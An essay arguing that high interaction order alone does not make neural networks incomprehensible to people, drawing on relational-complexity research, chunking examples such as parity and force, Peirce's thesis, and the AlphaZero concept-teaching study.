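In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) reject the conclusion that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, is beyond human comprehension. They searched it for concepts missing from human games and report that grandmasters could learn the ones they found.

### The premises about networks and capacity

Whether networks rely on interactions among more than four inputs depends on what counts as an input. They surely do when the inputs are pixels. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* illustrates an interaction with five pixels that form an edge, which anyone can see even though five exceeds the limit. The evidence is weaker for larger units. When the inputs to language models are randomly masked, groups of fewer than five inputs account for most of the variation in output.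 The "high-order" interactions reported in image classifiers are between pairs of patches, with many other patches visible.

Lou and colleagues found that high-order interactions often add little accuracy. On many of their datasets, a model that used only single inputs and selected pairs was about as accurate as the best unrestricted models, and sometimes more accurate. They suggest that limited data make complicated interactions hard to estimate, so leaving them out does little harm to accuracy. Their method is meant for problems with up to thousands of features, so the result may not hold for images and text.

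The human limit is soft and applies only to deliberate reasoning, where it has reasonable support. Even if both premises are true, the argument fails unless understanding an interaction requires processing all of its variables at once.

### Ways around the limit

Halford and colleagues, who proposed the limit, hold that it makes a task impossible only when people can neither chunk nor segment the task. They give the example of force, which people understand even though it ultimately depends on more than four dimensions.

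In terms of measured distances and times, force belongs to an irreducible relation among seven quantities. A physics student learns it in stages:

| Concept | Relation | Variables to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | V = s/t | 3 |
| Acceleration | A = (V₂ − V₁)/t | 4 |
| Force | F = MA | 3 |

Each stage turns a whole relation into one variable, or chunk, for the next. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* explains that a velocity of 60 represents 60 kilometres in one hour, 120 kilometres in two hours, and every other journey with the same ratio. The chunk works because the force depends on those distances and times only through the velocities, so a student who forgets the original distance loses nothing that the calculation needs.

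Segmentation can work without any advanced concepts. Suppose someone has to say whether a row of 20 bits contains an odd number of 1s. This is the parity function. By the masking formula, the interaction among all 20 bits has a size of 524,288. But the person can start with the answer "even", read one bit at a time, and switch the answer at every 1. For a row that begins 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the running answer is:

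| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer so far | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even |

Each step involves three things: the old answer, the new bit and the new answer. The person only has to remember one word, however long the row is. Each extra bit raises the interaction order by one and adds one step, but it doesn't make any step harder.

In one experiment, people found complex sentences incomprehensible mainly when the wording kept them from working in steps. Andrews and Halford asked people in 1994 to rate sentences in which they had to match words to between one and five roles, such as the subject or object of a verb. "The clown that the teacher that the actor liked watched laughed" has five roles. "The actor liked the teacher that watched the clown that laughed" also has five and states the same facts, but readers can fill the roles in order. Halford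 and colleagues report that people called only four- and five-role sentences incomprehensible. Five-role sentences received 88% of those judgements, and 96% of the judgements about five-role sentences were for ones with one clause nested inside another, like the first example.

### Planning the steps

A defender of the argument could reply that somebody has to work out the steps. In the puzzle that begins "Suppose five days after the day before yesterday is Friday", the steps are easy, and *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* attributes the difficulty to planning them. For the balance scale, a person can multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results, without any step that involves more than three variables. But Halford and colleagues say that to plan this method, the person has to represent how weight and distance on both sides determine the outcome. If planning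 always required representing every variable at once, a person could never find the steps for an interaction among 20 inputs.

This is a good reply, but it is about inventing a method rather than understanding one. Halford and colleagues say that people who can't represent a task's structure can't develop a strategy for it "without didactic help". With help, they may be able to. Children learn long multiplication from teachers, though hardly any would have invented it. Halford and colleagues add that such help is available for only a small share of the tasks people face. Nobody can teach a researcher how a newly trained network works, so the difficulty of planning is a real obstacle to finding out.

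A plan also doesn't have to contain every variable separately. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Halford and colleagues count six dimensions in planning the first move with three discs and eight with four, so ten discs would give 20. But a player can treat all the discs above the largest one as a single pyramid and plan to move it out of the way before moving the largest disc. This plan involves two objects and their two destinations. To move the pyramid, the player applies the same plan to the largest disc in it. The player can therefore solve a ten-disc puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, without considering more than four things at once.

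People can plan the parity calculation in much the same way. They only need to see that each 1 reverses the answer, a fact about one bit that applies to all 20, so they don't have to picture all the bits and their combinations. People can therefore represent a problem's structure with far fewer variables than the problem contains, provided the structure repeats.

Halford and colleagues also suggest, without evidence, that creative thought may involve relations with more than four arguments, because people don't yet know how to chunk or segment a new idea, and that this makes errors more likely. If they're right, the limit matters most while a researcher is still looking for the right chunks, and less once other people can learn them.

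### Hidden relations and blind calculation

Another reply is that chunks hide the relations inside them. A driver who treats velocity as a reading on a dial can't tell from the reading how velocity would change if the car covered the same distance in half the time. To work that out, the driver has to go back to distance and time. A physicist who uses chunks therefore never considers all seven quantities in the law of force together.

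But the physicist can unpack one chunk at a time. Halving the time t₁ doubles the first velocity. This reduces the difference between the velocities, and so reduces the acceleration and the force. Working this out takes several thoughts instead of one, but most people would still say that the physicist understands the law. If understanding required holding every variable in a single thought, people couldn't understand school physics either.

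A chunk causes trouble only when the answer depends on something the chunk leaves out. Velocity is enough to calculate force, but not to calculate how much fuel a journey uses, which also depends on distance. So the number of variables inside a chunk matters less than whether the rest of the problem depends on them separately.

A person can follow every step of a computation without understanding it. Researchers can already calculate any output of a network from its weights, and with enough patience someone could do this by hand, but they wouldn't learn from this how the network recognises a horse. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* makes a similar distinction about proportion. Someone can check that 4/8 = 12/24 by dividing on each side and comparing the results, but to see why this check is valid, they have to represent the structure of proportion.

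A person who understands parity can tell, without calculating, that changing one bit reverses the answer, that changing two leaves it the same, and that the order of the bits doesn't matter. They can tell because they know what the running answer means. Someone following the same instructions with "odd" and "even" replaced by "blip" and "blop" would get every answer right but might never notice any of this. Both people take the same steps with the same three variables, so the size of the steps can't explain the difference.

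### Why the largest step cannot be the measure

Halford and colleagues measure a task's complexity by the hardest step in the least demanding strategy available to people. For functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, no step needs more than three variables, because one can build every such function from gates such as AND, which take one or two bits and return one. A gate with two inputs is a ternary relation between those inputs and its output.

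One can build any yes-or-no function of 20 bits by listing every input for which the answer is yes, then using gates to compare a given input with each entry and check whether any matched. Each step is small, so if small steps were enough for comprehension, people could understand every such function, including ones that would take a lifetime to work through. If such a long strategy isn't "available" to people, the reason is its length rather than the size of its steps.

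A counting argument shows that most functions need very long strategies. There are 1,048,576 possible rows of 20 bits, so recording a function's one-bit answer to every row takes 1,048,576 bits. Describing a gate takes 36 bits: 4 to choose among the 16 possible two-input gates, and 16 for the source of each of its two inputs. A circuit with 29,000 gates therefore takes about 1,044,000 bits to describe, which is about 4,600 too few to give each function its own description. Each missing bit halves the share of functions that such circuits can compute, so practically all functions of 20 bits need more than 29,000 gates. Claude Shannon's 1949 work on switching circuits gives a closer estimate, that most functions of n bits need on the order of 2ⁿ/n components, or about 52,000 for 20 bits.

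Interaction order doesn't distinguish these functions from easy ones. If someone fills in the answers to all 1,048,576 rows by tossing a coin, the chance that the resulting function has an interaction order of 20 is more than 99.9%. Parity has the same order and needs only 19 gates. The table compares four functions of 20 bits, with a coin-toss function in the last row:

| Answer is yes if | Interaction order | Variables in largest step | Gates | Groups after 16 bits |
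|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the bits are 1 | 20 | 3 | 19 | 2 |
| The number of 1s is odd | 20 | 3 | 19 | 2 |
| At least 11 bits are 1 | 20 | 3 | About 100 | 6 |
| The coin landed heads for that row | 20 | 3 | About 52,000 | About 41,000 |

The last column shows how much a person has to remember. Someone who reads the bits in order and pauses after 16 has seen one of 65,536 possible beginnings. Two beginnings belong to the same group if they lead to the same answer whatever the last four bits are, so the person only needs to remember the group. For parity, the groups are "odd so far" and "even so far". To tell whether at least 11 bits are 1, the person needs a rough count of the 1s so far. Counts of six or fewer form one group, because the answer is already no, and counts of 11 or more form another, because it is already yes. Counts of 7, 8, 9 and 10 each form a group of their own.

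These groups are chunks in the same sense as a velocity of 60, which stands for many journeys with the same effect. Chunking hardly helps with the coin-toss function, because its 65,536 beginnings fall into about 41,000 groups, so the person still has to remember nearly every bit. The groups also have no description shorter than a list of their members.

A person with a printed list of the rows for which the answer is yes could avoid the memory problem. They would compare the 20 bits with each row in turn, remembering only whether the current row still matched. The list would have about half a million rows, so this could take up to ten million comparisons. The person would get the right answer without learning anything. How hard a function is to understand therefore depends on the number of steps, the number of intermediate results a person has to remember, and whether those results mean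 anything, none of which can be determined from the number of variables in one step.

### Peirce's thesis and relations as pairs

In the late nineteenth century, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce similarly held that relations with three arguments are enough to build all larger ones, but that relations with two are not. He compared a two-argument relation to a road without a fork. Any number of these roads joined end to end connect only two places, whereas roads with three-way forks can connect any number of places. Each step of the parity calculation is such a fork, with the old answer and the new bit coming in and the new answer going out to the next step.

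The reduction test gives the parity of 20 bits an effective arity of 21, counting the result, because it only allows tables made from the original columns. Peirce's method gives a different answer because it also allows new items that connect the smaller relations but don't appear in the final one, such as the running answer after each bit. Neither rule is wrong, but people who work in steps use intermediate results all the time, so a high arity by the reduction test does not show that a person has to think about that many things at once.

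New items can split a relation into pairs, but in Peirce's picture the new item can itself be a fork. For example, the name "event 1" split John's tennis game into pairs, but three roads meet at that name. This fits the objection by Halford and colleagues that creating the name requires all three items at once.

They also consider naming only part of a fact, such as "JT" for John and tennis, but object that this can't handle a case in which John plays tennis at both the school and the park. A second round of naming solves this by giving one name to "JT" and the school and another to "JT" and the park. Each act of naming involves two items and a new name, so a person could name a fact with any number of parts without considering more than three things at once.

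But arbitrary names don't make a relation easier to understand. A relation with a thousand unrelated facts needs about a thousand names, and someone who has learned them all still has to look up what each one stands for. "Odd so far" is also a name, but it covers half of all possible beginnings and has an obvious meaning. So although Peirce's thesis guarantees that a person can break a relation into small pieces, the pieces may not help them understand it.

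### What survives of the argument

High interaction order alone does not put a network beyond human comprehension, but people cannot grasp an interaction in one act of thought if it is irreducible in the chosen variables, is unfamiliar, and has no meaningful intermediate variables.

All three conditions are needed. If the relation is reducible, a person can deal with its parts separately, as a mechanic does with a checklist. If it's familiar, the person may already have a chunk for it, as readers do for the three tokens of "Oppenheimer". And if it has meaningful intermediate variables, the person can understand it in stages, as with force or parity.

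The restriction "in one act of thought" is important. A lock with five switches might open for 16 of the 32 possible combinations, chosen at random. Such a lock could easily meet all three conditions, and nobody would see at a glance how it works. But with enough practice, someone could learn all 32 combinations and become familiar with the lock, even though it would never make sense to them. Children memorise more than that when they learn the 36 different products in the multiplication tables from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9.

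If a lock has 20 switches and the settings that open it are chosen at random, nobody could ever understand it. There are more than a million settings, too many to memorise, and no short rule describes which ones open the lock. The number of switches alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because a lock that opens whenever an odd number of its 20 switches are up is easy to understand.

A network could learn a random function only by memorising it. The function's outputs are unrelated to one another, so someone who knew half a million of them could still only guess the rest. If a network does much better than guessing on inputs it has never seen, the function it has learned must have some regularity. This gives some support to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. It doesn't prove the conjecture, because a network might use a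 regularity that people would find neither short nor meaningful.

Networks also memorise some of their training data, which can be as arbitrary as a telephone directory. People understand what a directory is and how to use it, even though they can't learn the whole thing by heart. Similarly, there may be nothing more to understand about that part of a network than that it is a list of memorised facts.

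### What AlphaZero's concepts show

Schut and colleagues come closest to directly testing the conclusion that people can't understand what a network has learned. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass on to another and that helps the recipient with a task. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of AlphaZero's hidden states, and search for these directions using both the positions AlphaZero reaches and the lines of play it considers.

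They then keep only the concepts that contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and that they can teach to another AI agent that doesn't already have them. They make chess puzzles from each remaining concept. In one example, most players would capture with the rook and continue on the side of the board near the king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side.

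Four top grandmasters tried the puzzles, studied examples of AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards, and their comments suggested they understood its plans. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people currently lack but are able to grasp.

The study is small and compares the players only with their own earlier performance. Before any person sees the concepts, the second filter removes those that are hard to teach. The study is therefore good evidence that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are learnable, but it provides little evidence about the ones removed. The players were also among the best in the world, with an unusually large stock of chess chunks.

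Still, the details fit chunking well. Schut and colleagues observe that the new concepts often combine familiar chess concepts in ways that violate traditional principles. They suggest that people have fixed ideas about which concepts matter in a given position, while AlphaZero lacks them. That would explain why grandmasters had missed these plans, even if the plans didn't involve too many variables. A chess position can contain 32 pieces, so an interaction measured in pieces might have a very high order even when a grandmaster sees just a few familiar formations and one surprising way of using them.

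### Evidence that would count

To show that a network contains an interaction of the kind that survives, researchers would first have to find a large interaction among five or more units that people treat as separate. It should persist when they change the baseline or rescale the output in any way. Then they would have to test each of the three conditions.

It helps to check whether the network's behaviour depends on the interaction. Lou and colleagues describe a method called Grove, which compares an unrestricted model with one that can't represent a particular interaction. For a pair of inputs, the restricted model is the sum of two functions, each ignoring one member of the pair. For five inputs, it would be the sum of five functions, each ignoring a different input. If the best model of this form imitates the network almost perfectly, the five-way interaction hardly matters. Lou and colleagues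 warn that Grove takes an extremely large amount of computation even for pairs, so researchers could only use it on a few promising groups of inputs.

Irreducibility is easy to confirm if the inputs and output are yes-or-no, because researchers only need to find one case in which changing any single input changes the network's answer. For outputs with many decimal places, they would first have to decide which differences count as changes.

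Intermediate variables are harder to rule out. With six binary inputs, researchers could fix three, record how the network responds to all eight settings of the other three, and repeat this for every setting of the fixed three. If the resulting eight sets of responses fall into two or three groups, the network treats the fixed inputs as a single variable with two or three values, and researchers would next need to find out what that variable means. If all eight sets differ, this division doesn't reduce the fixed inputs to a simpler variable, and researchers would have to try the other divisions.

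They could also look for intermediate variables in the network's hidden states, since every network computes its output through many intermediate results. But their tools might miss some of these variables. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook concepts that don't correspond to a single direction.

In the last test, volunteers would study examples of the interaction, with notes and plenty of time, and then predict the network's output in new cases. Another group would do the same for an interaction, such as parity, that has the same number of inputs and a known intermediate variable. If people learned the second interaction but only memorised examples of the first, the number of inputs could not explain the difference, and the missing intermediate variable would be the best explanation.

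Even that would not prove that the interaction is permanently incomprehensible, because someone might later find a variable that makes it understandable. For example, a student who had seen only tables of distances, times, masses and forces might conclude that they followed no intelligible rule, until somebody thought of dividing distance by time.
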